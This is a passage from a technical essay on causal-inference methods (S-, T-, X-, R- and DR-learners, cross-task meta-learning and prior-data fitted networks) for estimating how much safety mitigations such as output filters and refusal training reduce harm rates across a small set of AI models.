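The weakness is that the base learner may barely use the mitigation. If the base learner is a decision tree with a single split, splitting on type and splitting on the filter fit the data in the invented example equally well. If the tree splits on type, it predicts the same result with and without the filter, so the estimated effect is zero for every model. If it splits on the filter, the estimate for every model is −24 points, which is the raw difference between filtered and unfiltered models and includes the bias from developers' choices.

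Künzel and colleagues show the same problem in real data from an experiment in which canvassers talked to people in Miami about prejudice against transgender people. Among 501 participants, the conversations raised a tolerance score by 0.22 on average, with a standard error of 0.072. The S-learner with a random forest gave a much lower average, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. The trees mostly split on participants' earlier attitudes because these predicted their later attitudes so well.

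The T-learner ("T" for two) avoids this by fitting one model to the treated cases and another to the untreated ones, then subtracting:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

In the invented example, it gives the true effects: 10 − 20 = −10 points for type A and 20 − 40 = −20 points for type B. It does especially well when harm rates with and without the mitigation follow unrelated patterns, because then data from one group doesn't help estimate harm rates in the other.

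Subtracting two separate fits can also make a filter's effect seem to vary when it doesn't. Suppose the harm rate of type A models falls by 2 points with each doubling of size, with or without the filter. Eight filtered models may be enough to find that slope, but with only two unfiltered models, the analyst would probably just use their average. Subtracting the sloping line from the flat one would then make the filter look 2 points more effective with each doubling, even though its effect doesn't depend on size. Nie and Wager (2017) point out in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that simplifying each fit separately can push the estimated effect away from zero even when the true effect is zero everywhere.

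Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, simulated 1,000 observations of a treatment that had no effect. The outcome followed a jagged curve, and the probability of treatment was 0.1 on one side of the range and 0.9 on the other. The T-learner smoothed the curve differently in the treated and untreated groups, so it estimated an effect that rose and fell across the range. Over 500 repetitions, doubly robust methods reduced the squared bias by a factor of about 100.

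### The X-learner

Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for data in which one group is much larger than the other. The analyst fits μ̂₁ and μ̂₀, as in the T-learner, and uses them to estimate each model's unobserved outcome. The imputed effect is Y − μ̂₀(x) for a model with the mitigation and μ̂₁(x) − Y for a model without it. In type A, a filtered model with a harm rate of 14% has an imputed effect of 14 − 20 = −6 points, and an unfiltered model with a harm rate of 26% has one of 10 − 26 = −16 points.

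The analyst then predicts the imputed effects from the traits, separately in each group. This gives τ̂₁(x) from the models with the mitigation and τ̂₀(x) from those without it. The final estimate is a weighted average, usually with the propensity as the weight:

τ̂(x) = ê(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − ê(x)) τ̂₁(x).

For type A, τ̂₀ gets a weight of 0.8. Its imputed effects rely on μ̂₁, which comes from eight filtered models, whereas τ̂₁ relies on an average of only two unfiltered models.

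Unlike the T-learner, the X-learner lets the analyst choose a simple form for the effect even if the harm rates need a complicated one. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated cases, many untreated ones and a constant effect. The T-learner subtracts a jagged curve from a straight line, so its estimated effect is jagged, while the X-learner's estimate is close to the constant. But errors in μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ carry over into the imputed effects, and the X-learner does not correct them.

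### The R-learner

Nie and Wager's R-learner, named after the statistician Robinson and after "residual", removes what the traits predict before it looks for an effect. Because m(x) = μ₀(x) + e(x)τ(x), each model with harm rate Y and mitigation status A (1 or 0) satisfies

Y − m(x) = (A − e(x)) τ(x) + noise.

The analyst estimates m and e, then chooses the function τ that minimises the sum of the squared errors

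[(Y − m̂(x)) − (A − ê(x)) τ(x)]².

For type A, m is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12%. A filtered model at its expected 10% is 2 points below m and has A − e = 0.2, so the implied effect is −2/0.2 = −10 points. An unfiltered model at its expected 20% is 8 points above m and has A − e = −0.8, so the implied effect is again 8/(−0.8) = −10 points. Noise makes these ratios vary. The filtered model at 14% gives an effect of +10 points, but the sum of squares weights each ratio by (A − e)², which is only 0.04 for this model. The unfiltered model at 26% gives −17.5 points, with a weight of 0.64.

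Separating the steps lets the analyst use a flexible method for m and e and a simple one for τ. Nie and Wager tested this on data from a trial of phone calls urging people to vote. The calls had no detectable effect, so the researchers added an artificial one to check the estimates against. They trained on 100,000 voters. The mean squared error was 0.00047 when they estimated τ with the lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and 0.00123 when they used boosting, a more flexible method that adds up many small trees. If a simple model of the effect works better with 100,000 cases, a complicated one is very hard to justify with twenty cases.

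The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) also recommends working with residuals when the true effect is constant or simple, because the estimates then vary less than the DR-learner's. But this method gives more weight to kinds of models for which the mitigation is neither rare nor universal. If five of the ten B models had the filter instead of two, an analyst who fitted one common effect would get −16.1 points, not the true average of −15, because each B model would carry more weight than each A model.

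Estimation is also harder when a mitigation has several versions, such as a keyword list and a trained classifier. Acharki, Lugo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects*, extended the recipes to treatments with more than two levels. They warn against collapsing the levels into yes and no, because a difference in which version a case received can then be mistaken for a difference in how cases respond. Recording the version avoids this, but minimizing the R-learner's sum of squares then no longer gives a unique solution unless the analyst adds a penalty for complexity.

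### The DR-learner and double robustness

The DR-learner ("doubly robust") starts from the T-learner's estimate and corrects it using each model's residual, which is its measured harm rate minus the rate predicted for its group. The analyst computes a pseudo-outcome for every model,

φ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + A (Y − μ̂₁(x)) / ê(x) − (1 − A)(Y − μ̂₀(x)) / (1 − ê(x)),

and then predicts φ from the traits. Dividing by the propensity makes the few unfiltered A models stand in for all ten.

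Type A has a propensity of 0.8. The filtered model's harm rate of 14% is 4 points above its expected rate, so its pseudo-outcome is −10 + 4/0.8 = −5. The unfiltered model's harm rate of 26% is 6 points above its expected rate, so its pseudo-outcome is −10 − 6/0.2 = −40, although no filter could remove 40 points from a harm rate of 26%. Pseudo-outcomes are correct only on average, so any single one can be far from the model's own effect.

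With the correction, the DR-learner's average is right if either the predicted harm rates or the propensity is right. Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts 30% for unfiltered A models instead of 20%. The T-learner's estimate for type A is then −20 points. In the DR-learner, a typical unfiltered model has a residual of −10 points, which adds 10/0.2 = 50 to its pseudo-outcome. Since such models make up a fifth of the type, the average rises by 10 points to the correct −10. If instead the harm rates are right and the propensity is wrong, the residuals average zero, so the wrong divisor doesn't bias the result. If both are wrong, with predicted harm at 30% and the propensity at 0.5, the average is −16.

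In general the error in the average pseudo-outcome is

(e − ê) × [(μ₁ − μ̂₁)/ê + (μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − ê)].

The product of the errors in the estimated harm rates and propensities is zero if either error is zero, and small if both are fairly small. Kennedy used this product to show that the DR-learner can approach the accuracy of a method that knows the true harm rates and propensities, even when the analyst estimates both only moderately well. But the analyst estimates both from the same recorded traits, so if a confounder is missing from the records, both estimates are wrong and double robustness doesn't help.

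The other danger is that rare cases can have a large influence on the average. If the other nine type A models are exactly at their expected rates, the unfiltered model at 26% moves the average effect for type A from −10 to −13 points, while the filtered model at 14% moves it only to −9.5. Sampling noise is magnified in the same way. For an unfiltered harm rate of 20% on 500 prompts, the standard error of 1.8 points becomes 9 points in the pseudo-outcome. If the propensity were 0.95, the divisor for an unfiltered model would be 0.05, and a residual of 6 points would produce a pseudo-outcome of −130.

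Other estimators also depend heavily on those two unfiltered models. When type is the only trait and the analyst fits a separate value for each type, the T-, X-, R- and DR-learners all reduce to the same difference in averages. With more traits, though, a flexible base learner can single out the model with the pseudo-outcome of −40 and attribute that value to whatever is unusual about the model, such as an early release date. The divisor is also uncertain, because eight filtered models out of ten are compatible with a true propensity of 0.7 or 0.9. The multiplier on an unfiltered model's residual would then be 3.3 or 10 instead of 5.

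### Cross-fitting

A flexible base learner can partly memorise the cases it trains on. If μ̂₀ reproduces the unfiltered model's 26% harm rate, that model's residual falls to zero and the DR-learner's correction disappears. Cross-fitting prevents this by fitting the harm rates and propensities on one part of the data and computing the residuals and the effect on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the results.

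Kennedy's version splits the data into three parts, one for the propensity, one for the harm rates and one for the final step. Optional cross-fitting rotates their roles. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) uses two halves. With twenty models, even splitting in half often fails, because about 72% of random splits leave at least one half without one of the four combinations of type and filter. For example, a random split puts both unfiltered A models in the same half 47% of the time, and the other half then has none from which to estimate μ₀ for that type. The same can happen with the two filtered B models.

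The analyst can instead hold out one model at a time, but this amplifies the noise. Suppose the two unfiltered A models have harm rates of 26% and 14%. The prediction for each then comes only from the other, so the residuals are +12 and −12 points and the pseudo-outcomes are −64 and +44. These still average −10, but a base learner that fits patterns in them will estimate a very large difference between two models that differ only by noise.

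Okasa (2022), in *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects*, compared the options in simulations. He recommended cross-fitting only for large samples, and using all the data in every step for small ones. His base learner was a random forest, which already gives some protection against overfitting because he could predict each case using only the trees that hadn't trained on it.

### Which recipe works best with how many cases?

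Okasa simulated data in which each case had 100 recorded traits, only a few of which mattered, and about a quarter of the cases were treated. True effects ranged from −1 to 3, and the noise in the outcome had a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average error of the estimated effects.

| Recipe | 500 cases | 2,000 cases | 8,000 cases | 32,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
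| T-learner | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| X-learner, all data | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| R-learner, all data | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| DR-learner, all data | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| DR-learner, cross-fitted | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The cross-fitted DR-learner ranks joint last with 500 cases but first with 32,000. Okasa recommends the X-learner when the smaller group makes up about 15% of the cases or less, or when it makes up about a quarter of a few hundred or a few thousand cases. When the groups are equal in size, he prefers the DR- and R-learners, though he considers the T-learner reasonable for small samples. He advises against the S-learner altogether. Künzel and colleagues compared the S-, T- and X-learners and found that none was best overall. They suggest the X-learner as a rule of thumb unless the effect is probably zero for most cases. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation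 Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) identifies the X- and R-learners as strong choices, based on several earlier simulation studies.

None of this evidence comes from samples nearly as small as twenty models. Okasa's smallest samples have 500 cases. Guessing the true average effect for every case would give an error of about 0.78 if his simulated traits were independent, though they were somewhat correlated. Even with 500 cases, the best recipe's error was only slightly lower than that.

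His second test shows more clearly how little an analyst can learn about modest variation from 500 cases. It combines student traits from a real education trial with artificial effects, all between 0.098 and 0.278. Guessing 0.188 for every student would be wrong by at most 0.09, while the best recipe had an average error of 0.103 with 500 students. However, an analyst wouldn't know in advance that 0.188 was the ideal guess.

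### Thirty-two cells for twenty models

Four yes-or-no traits divide models into 16 kinds. Each kind can have the mitigation or lack it, which makes 32 cells, so 20 models leave at least 12 cells empty. If each model were equally likely to fall in any cell, about 15 cells would be occupied, and only three or four of the 16 kinds would include models both with and without the mitigation. For all other kinds, the estimated effect is an extrapolation. Recording which of three versions of the mitigation a model has, or that it has none, would double the cells to 64.

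An analyst can't detect these gaps from the usual confidence intervals. In a simulation based on voting data, with 50,000 training cases, Künzel and colleagues assigned everyone aged between 30 and 40 to the untreated group. The data then contained no information about the effect at those ages, so the confidence intervals there should have been extremely wide. Instead, they were narrower than at other ages and contained the true effect much less often.

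Noise also makes the occupied cells hard to use. Suppose that harm rates in the invented example vary between models of the same type and filter status with a standard deviation of 8 points. The estimated effect for each type then has a standard error of 8 × √(1/8 + 1/2), or 6.3 points, and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 8.9 points. The true difference of 10 points is only 1.1 times that standard error. With the same proportions of filtered models, a study would need about 125 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

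Regularised methods, such as the lasso, penalise complexity, and analysts usually choose the penalty strength that best predicts held-out cases. In an R-learner with a lasso, the penalty falls on differences in the effect between kinds of models. When such a difference is about as large as its standard error, the chosen penalty often removes it, much as partial pooling pulls noisy results towards the average. The forecast is then −15 points for both types, which is 5 points too high for one and 5 points too low for the other. Nie and Wager saw this in simulations with 10,000 cases, where no method did much better than assuming the same effect for everyone once the noise was large enough.

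If a regularised analysis of twenty models finds no variation in a mitigation's effect, that is weak evidence that the mitigation works equally well on all of them. With so few models, the number of traits matters more than the choice of estimator. An analyst would do better to choose one or two traits in advance, based on how the mitigation works, and fit a simple regression that lets the effect depend on them.

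### Which traits to use

A model trait is useful if adjusting for it removes confounding or if it explains why the effect varies. The analyst must also be able to record it for the target model.

Estimators can use a model's size when its developer discloses it. Family, meaning a group of models with shared architecture and training data, captures many differences that nobody records separately, but it helps little with a model from a new family. Release date is a proxy for gradual changes in training methods. But if developers all adopt a mitigation at about the same time, the date almost determines which models have it, and overlap fails. Capability scores summarize many differences in one or two numbers. They are safest to use for mitigations outside the model, such as filters, because refusal training might change the scores.

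The harm rate without the mitigation looks like a more promising predictor. In Ri and colleagues' tests of reasoning-model defences, the fine-tuning method STAR-1 worked best on the model with the highest initial attack success rate and did the most damage on the model with the lowest. Across the four models, the correlation between the initial rate and the change in that rate was −0.95. For a fifth model with an average initial rate, a regression on the initial rate would narrow the 95% prediction interval for the change from ±142 points to about ±70.

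There are good reasons to distrust that correlation. It comes from four models, and such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results. The initial rate is also used to calculate the change, which is the final rate minus the initial one. If STAR-1 brought every model to about the same final rate, models that started higher would automatically show larger drops. That would still be useful for forecasting, but the analyst should then predict the final rate directly. For data filtering, the developer can't measure the initial rate in advance.

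A richer option is to record how each model responds to a fixed set of prompts without the mitigation. These responses could show, for instance, whether a model hedges or refuses outright. They contain far more numbers than there are models, so the analyst must first reduce them to a few coordinates.

With the DR-learner, an analyst can adjust for confounding by including many traits when estimating harm rates and propensities, then predict the pseudo-outcomes from only a few. For example, a developer could adjust for the release dates of earlier models but forecast from the unmitigated harm rate alone. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023), a study of patients with gallbladder inflammation, uses the DR-learner this way and notes that the R-learner may need quite different methods for the same task.

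### Models of one family are not independent cases

The mathematical guarantees for these recipes assume independent cases, and models from one family share training data, staff and often safety methods. A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this matters for an average. If n models come in families of k, and the correlation between members of a family is ρ, they carry as much information as

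n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. For twenty models in four families of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/3, or about seven. With a correlation of 0.8 it is fewer than five.

Comparing models within a family can also help. If a developer released some members with the filter and some without, the comparison cancels out whatever they share. But when each developer applies one policy to all its models, filtered models can only be compared with unfiltered ones from other developers' families, which mixes the filter's effect with other differences between developers.

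Related models also undermine cross-fitting. If models from the same family are in both the training and held-out parts, the base learner has been trained on something close to the held-out case, so its errors look smaller than they would on an unfamiliar model. Keeping each family in one part prevents this. Holding out whole families also tests the forecast more realistically when the target model comes from a new family, but four families allow only four such tests.

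### Prompts as cases

If each prompt counts as a case, an evaluator can reach the sample sizes in Okasa's simulations. For a filter, the evaluator can also observe each prompt's outcome both with and without it. Künzel and colleagues motivate the X-learner by imagining this situation, in which the analyst sees every individual effect and can predict it directly from the traits, without propensities or imputed outcomes. If running every prompt twice is too expensive, the evaluator can choose at random which prompts get the filter. The propensity is then known, which removes one source of error from the R- and DR-learners.

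Estimating the effect separately for each type of prompt helps when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a filter lowers the harm rate by 30 points on chemistry prompts and by 5 on requests for malware. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it lowers the overall rate by 17.5 points. If only a tenth of the harmful requests in real use concern chemistry and the rest concern malware, it lowers the rate by 7.5 points. Prompts can also be related, for example when an evaluator applies the same jailbreak to a hundred requests, so variants of one attack should be kept in the same fold during cross-fitting.

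These estimates apply to another model only if the effect on each kind of prompt carries over. Combining the two approaches by stacking 500 prompts from each of twenty released models gives a table of 10,000 rows but at most twenty independent cases, because the mitigation varies only between models. Software that treats the rows as independent will report standard errors that are far too small, and splitting the rows at random for cross-fitting will put prompts from the same model in both the training and held-out data.

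## Can a method learn from many past tasks to estimate an effect from a few data?

Twenty models are too few to show how a mitigation's effect depends on more than one or two traits. But an analyst with data from many similar estimation problems may be able to reuse what those problems have in common. In cross-task meta-learning, each problem, with its own cases, treatment and outcomes, is called a task. The method trains on many past tasks and learns to estimate the effect in a new one from a few cases.

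Cross-task meta-learning is unrelated to meta-learners such as the T-learner and DR-learner, despite the similar names, as Iwata and Chikahara (2023) point out in *Meta-Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Closed-Form Solvers*. A meta-learner is a procedure for analysing one dataset, while cross-task meta-learning means "learning to learn" from many datasets. Iwata and Chikahara combine the two by using a DR-learner inside a cross-task method. Their motivating example is a small hospital with few patient records, which could learn from the records of many other hospitals.

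Partial pooling is a simple form of cross-task learning. It learns only two numbers from past tasks, the average effect and the between-model spread. The methods in this section learn thousands of numbers, so they can capture how an effect depends on traits, but they need far more past tasks.

### Models or mitigations as tasks

One way to apply this to mitigations is to treat each model as a task and each prompt as a case. The past tasks are models that evaluators tested with and without the mitigation, and the new task is the target model, tested on perhaps ten prompts. Evaluators have many prompts but few models. Ri and colleagues used 2,500 harmful prompts to test defences for reasoning models, but on only four models, and Naik and colleagues tested their guardrails on six. An output filter works with almost any model, so a well-funded evaluator could perhaps test one on a few dozen open-weight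 models, though many would come from the same families. To test refusal training, the evaluator would first have to train a second version of each model.

The other way is to treat each mitigation as a task and each model as a case. The new task is then a new mitigation that evaluators have tried on a few models, and the target model is one more case. Ri and colleagues' data contain nine such tasks with four cases each. Pooling several studies would add mitigations, but it probably wouldn't provide hundreds of models for each one.

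An analyst could also count each model-mitigation pair as a task, which would turn the same data into 36 tasks with 2,500 prompts each. But these tasks involve only four models, so they still contain little information about how a fifth would differ.

Using fewer test cases is also less helpful here than in a hospital. Testing a filter on 500 prompts costs little more than testing it on ten, unless each case is expensive, such as an attack by a human red-teamer. For refusal training or data filtering, most of the cost is in training the model rather than running prompts. To avoid that cost, a method has to predict the effect without any results from the mitigated target model.

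### Imitating a large sample with a small one

Iwata and Chikahara's method learns from past tasks and needs a few cases from the new task, some with the treatment and some without.

1. For each past task, fit an ordinary estimator of conditional effects to all the data. Its estimates become the training targets, because nobody can observe the true effects.
2. Draw a small support set from one past task, such as three treated and three untreated cases, and a separate query set of 40 cases.
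3. Using only the support set, estimate the effect for each case in the query set.
4. Compare these estimates with the targets, adjust the shared parameters to reduce the difference, and repeat with another task.

The shared parameters are mainly those of the encoders, neural networks that turn the traits of a case into a list of 32 numbers. The part specific to each task is simple enough to calculate with a formula. For the propensity, the method averages the encoded treated cases and the encoded untreated cases, and checks which average a new case is closer to. For the outcomes it uses ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients:

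θ̂ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀy,

where Z contains the encoded cases, y their outcomes, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. The method then computes the DR-learner's pseudo-outcomes and fits a second ridge regression to them. It skips cross-fitting because there are too few cases to split.

The penalty λ shrinks the estimate towards zero. Suppose the encoder gives every case the single number 1 and three cases have pseudo-outcomes of −10, −20 and −30 points. The formula then reduces to −60 / (3 + λ), so the estimate is −20 without a penalty and −15 with λ = 1. The method learns λ from past tasks, so those tasks determine how far a few noisy cases move the estimate from zero. Partial pooling is similar, but it pulls the estimate towards the average of past effects.

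An earlier method, *MetaCI* (2019), instead learns starting weights from which a network needs only a few steps of training on a new task. It uses an algorithm called Reptile, which trains the network on one task for a few steps, moves the starting weights slightly towards the result, and repeats this with other tasks. *MetaCI* measured errors in the average effect. Iwata and Chikahara compared errors in individual effects, using an adapted version of MetaCI with an algorithm related to Reptile and their own training targets.

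The experiments used two collections of 100 tasks each, with 70 for training, 10 for tuning and 20 for testing. The first was fully simulated, with 10,000 cases per task and 25 traits per case. The second combined the real traits of 747 infants, from a trial of an early education programme, with simulated outcomes. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated effects when each method had 6 or 14 cases from a new task.

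| Method | Simulated, 6 cases | Simulated, 14 cases | Infants, 6 cases | Infants, 14 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form cross-task method | 4.94 | 4.74 | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| MetaCI, adapted | 5.30 | 5.30 | 2.78 | 2.76 |
| S-learner | 5.00 | 4.88 | 3.46 | 1.98 |
| X-learner | 11.00 | 10.36 | 2.56 | 3.04 |
| DR-learner | 176 | 2,942 | 208 | 746 |
| Difference in means | 5.58 | 5.47 | 2.75 | 2.72 |

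The ordinary DR-learner fails completely because it divides by propensities, some close to zero, that are estimated from only a few cases. The cross-task method uses the same correction but avoids this problem because it learned from past tasks how to estimate propensities safely. With six infants, its error is about half that of the best method trained on the new task alone.

On the simulated tasks, though, the cross-task method barely beats the S-learner, and with 6 or 10 cases the difference isn't statistically significant. The S-learner used a plain linear regression, which estimates the same effect for every case. The cross-task method therefore learned almost nothing about how effects vary between cases.

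The simulated tasks have less in common than the infant tasks. The five traits that change the effect were chosen at random for each simulated task, so past tasks couldn't show which traits would matter in the next one. The infant tasks all use the same 747 infants and the same formula for outcomes, with different coefficients. Mitigation tasks would probably be less alike than the infant tasks, because both the models and their training change.

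The training targets are also essential. Iwata and Chikahara trained the same network on a more conventional objective, predicting held-out treatments and outcomes instead of matching the large-sample effects. With six infants, its error rose from 1.36 to 2.91, slightly worse than the plain difference in means. Precise targets require past tasks with many cases, so this method can't use mitigations as tasks when evaluators have tested each one on only four models. With models as tasks and thousands of prompts as cases, the targets would be precise, but there would be far fewer than 70 tasks.

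### Predicting an effect from a description

A developer who must choose training data before the main run has no results from the mitigated model. *Zero-shot causal learning* (Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in medicine, predicting how a new drug will affect a patient before anyone has taken it. Its method, CaML, treats each drug as a task. For each one, it collects patients who took the drug and a sample who didn't, then estimates the effect on each patient by filling in the outcome that wasn't observed, as the X-learner does. CaML then trains a single neural network across all the drugs to predict these effects from the patient's traits and a description of the drug. For a new drug, the analyst needs its description but no data from patients who have taken it.

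The researchers used insurance claims from 30.6 million patients and 745 drugs to predict pancytopenia, a dangerous shortage of blood cells. They tested how well each method identified the patients whom a new drug would harm most. Among the 0.1% of patients that CaML ranked highest, the drugs raised the estimated risk by 48 percentage points more than among all patients who took them. The difference was 47 points for the best estimator trained on the new drug's own patients, and 40 points for the best other method trained without such data.

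This test measures how well a method ranks patients, and a method can rank patients well while getting the size of every effect wrong. A developer choosing a mitigation needs the size of the effect. Some patients are also probably vulnerable to many drugs, which would help any method that had learned from other drugs.

A second experiment, covering 10,325 chemical compounds and 99 lines of cancer cells, did measure errors in the estimated size of effects. Laboratories can treat one copy of a cell line and leave another untreated, so they can observe both outcomes. For the 50 genes that responded most, CaML's error was 3.56, only 6% lower than the 3.78 of a baseline that used only averages, even with thousands of compounds to learn from. Training the same network without Reptile, the meta-learning algorithm, gave an error of 3.57, so Reptile contributed almost nothing in this experiment.

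To forecast for a new AI model, an analyst could have the description refer to the model instead of the treatment. The network would learn a function τ(w, x), where w describes the model and x the prompt. This fits the developer's problem well because it needs no results from the mitigated target model. But Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that one function covers all tasks and that similar descriptions go with similar effects. The fine-tuning method STAR-1 helped Qwen3-8B and harmed GPT-OSS-20B, so the description would have to include whatever caused that difference, and nobody has established the cause.

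The method also needs many tasks. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the prediction error under simplified assumptions. One important term in this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about six times larger with 20 tasks than with 745. Adding patients (or, for mitigations, prompts) makes the estimated effects less noisy, but it doesn't reduce the part of the term that depends on how sharply effects change with the intervention's description.

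### Borrowing from the closest past task

When there are too few tasks to learn a general rule, an analyst can look for one past task that closely resembles the new one. *Transfer Learning for Individual Treatment Effect Estimation* (Aloui, Dong and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate network on each past task, measures how far each task is from the new one, copies the network from the closest, and continues training it on the new task's few cases.

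Their distance is based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's error is to small changes in its weights. They compute this matrix for the past network twice, once with the past task's data and once with the new task's, and treat the tasks as close if the two matrices are similar. They repeat the comparison with the treatment labels swapped and keep the smaller distance, since swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the effect. On four datasets with known effects, networks from closer tasks predicted the unobserved outcomes more accurately.

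The paper reports that transfer can reduce the data required by up to 95%. That figure comes from a fully simulated dataset, where 50 cases with transfer did better than 2,000 without it. Transfer reduced the number of cases needed by 81% and 87.5% on two datasets based on physics equations, and by 80% on the infant data, from 747 to 150.

In all these tests the past tasks were unusually similar to the new one. For the infants, the researchers took a simulation formula with a constant of 4 and created nine past tasks by changing the constant to 4.1, 4.2 and so on up to 4.9, with equally small changes to the coefficients. One of the physics datasets describes a hot object cooling at different speeds. A developer would rarely have a past model this similar to the target model. If GPT-OSS-20B had been the target for STAR-1, a developer would have predicted a drop in attack success from any of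 the other three models in Ri and colleagues' study, whichever was closest.

Aloui and colleagues also derive a lower bound on a transferred network's error in estimating an effect. The bound is the network's error on observed outcomes plus a share of its error on unobserved ones. It doesn't hold in general, because the errors on the two outcomes can cancel. If a network overestimates the harm rate by 5 points both with and without a filter, its estimate of the filter's effect is exactly right. The proof wrongly sets the term for this cancellation to zero.

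The paper's practical warning is still correct, since a good fit to the observed outcomes doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the effect. Suppose a small test on the target model used chemistry prompts only with the filter and malware prompts only without it. A transferred network could match every result and still be badly wrong about chemistry prompts without the filter. The paper's upper bounds on the error depend on how much the outcomes in the two tasks differ, which the analyst largely doesn't know for a new model.

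### Networks trained on simulated tasks

If real past tasks are scarce, researchers can simulate millions of them. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on such simulated tasks. It takes a whole dataset as input and predicts the outcome of a new case without further training. TabPFN, a well-known example, makes ordinary predictions from tables of data. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) uses its title as the name for prior-data fitted networks trained to estimate causal effects.

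In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained one such network. At each step, a program generates a random causal system with its own variables, equations and noise. It produces a dataset in which the system determines who gets the treatment, then sets the treatment itself and records the results. The network learns to predict these results from the first dataset. After training on millions of such systems, it can take a real dataset and return a prediction at once. The network is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and was trained in 48 hours on one consumer graphics card.

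Do-PFN beat standard estimators of conditional effects across six kinds of simulated causal system, and it did well on small datasets, in tests with as few as five rows. Every method did worse when a confounder was missing from the data, though Do-PFN appropriately reported high uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that they have barely tested it on real data. They also haven't covered data whose rows depend on each other, as they do for models from one family.

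The networks differ mainly in their priors, the expectations about what datasets look like that they learn from simulated training data. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main networks. Do-PFN's simulations include systems in which the effect can't be determined from the data. In CausalPFN's simulations, the treatment always depends only on recorded traits, so its estimates are valid only if unconfoundedness holds. CausalFM, introduced in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), has separate versions for situations such as adjusting for recorded confounders or using an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing who gets treated.

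The choice of prior matters a great deal. On a version of the infant data, Danisman and colleagues found a root mean squared error of 6.07 for Do-PFN and 0.82 for a retrained CausalPFN. Unconfoundedness holds in those data by design, which probably explains much of CausalPFN's advantage. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) reports an error for CausalPFN of 0.21 when adjusting for recorded traits was enough, but 0.52 when the prior didn't fit because the setting called for an instrument.

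An analyst may not need a specially trained causal network. *Causal Foundation Models* reports that such networks do better than ordinary table-prediction networks applied directly to causal problems. But in the benchmark of *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, a recent TabPFN used as the base learner in a DR-learner had the lowest error when recorded traits were sufficient, at 0.14, compared with 0.21 for CausalPFN, 0.23 for CausalFM and 0.36 for Do-PFN. When the amount of input data made the task hardest, TabPFN in an S-learner and CausalFM, both at 0.27, were slightly ahead of the DR-learner version at 0.29, while CausalPFN's error rose to 0.45. The errors varied enough that the small differences mean little.

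### When the prior expects too little confounding

The prior can also introduce bias, even when the analyst has recorded every confounder. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) measures confounding in the simulated training data as the true average effect minus the raw difference between treated and untreated cases, in standard deviations of the outcome. In 512 datasets drawn from each prior, this gap was usually close to zero, probably because random simulations rarely make the treatment and the outcome depend strongly on the same traits.

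Under such a prior, raw comparisons are likely to be nearly right, so a network with this prior may adjust too little for confounders that are plainly in the data. Melnychuk and colleagues show that this bias can persist however much data the network is given, or fade too slowly for its uncertainty estimates to be reliable.

In the invented example of twenty models and one output filter, the true average effect is −15 points and the raw difference is −24, a gap of 9 points, or 0.66 standard deviations of the observed harm rates. Melnychuk and colleagues set this gap to about 0.5 standard deviations in a simulation meant to represent strong confounding. Developers' choices could therefore easily create more confounding than is typical under these networks' prior. Melnychuk and colleagues' theory concerns large samples, and the prior would have even more influence on an estimate from only twenty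 rows.

The researchers propose a correction that, like the DR-learner's, adds residuals weighted by the propensity. It can restore agreement with standard estimators in large samples without retraining the network, and it changes little if the network's estimate is already unbiased. But it needs good estimates of the propensity. In a simulation, the error that the correction depends on began to rise again with more than 5,000 training cases, apparently because TabPFN estimated propensities near 0 and 1 poorly. If nearly all developers of a certain kind of model use a mitigation, its propensity is near 1.

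### What simulated benchmarks can't test

Except for networks that also train on confounded systems, such as Do-PFN, these methods assume unconfoundedness and overlap in every task. If developers chose mitigations for the same unrecorded reason in every past task, the training targets all share the resulting bias, and adding more tasks doesn't cancel it. Iwata and Chikahara leave unrecorded confounders to future work.

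The methods also assume that new tasks come from the same population as the old ones. Iwata and Chikahara state this explicitly, CaML relies on a single function for all interventions, and a pretrained network depends on real datasets resembling the simulations it was trained on. This assumption is doubtful for AI models. A target model may have a new architecture or a kind of safety training that no past model had, and its developer may have chosen that training because of problems with past models.

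Most of the benchmarks can't test whether these assumptions hold. Scoring an estimate requires knowing the true effect, which is rarely known for real data, so researchers simulate the outcomes and often the treatment choices too. In most of these simulations, the recorded traits include every confounder and the test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks, so a good score shows only that a method estimates well when its assumptions are true.

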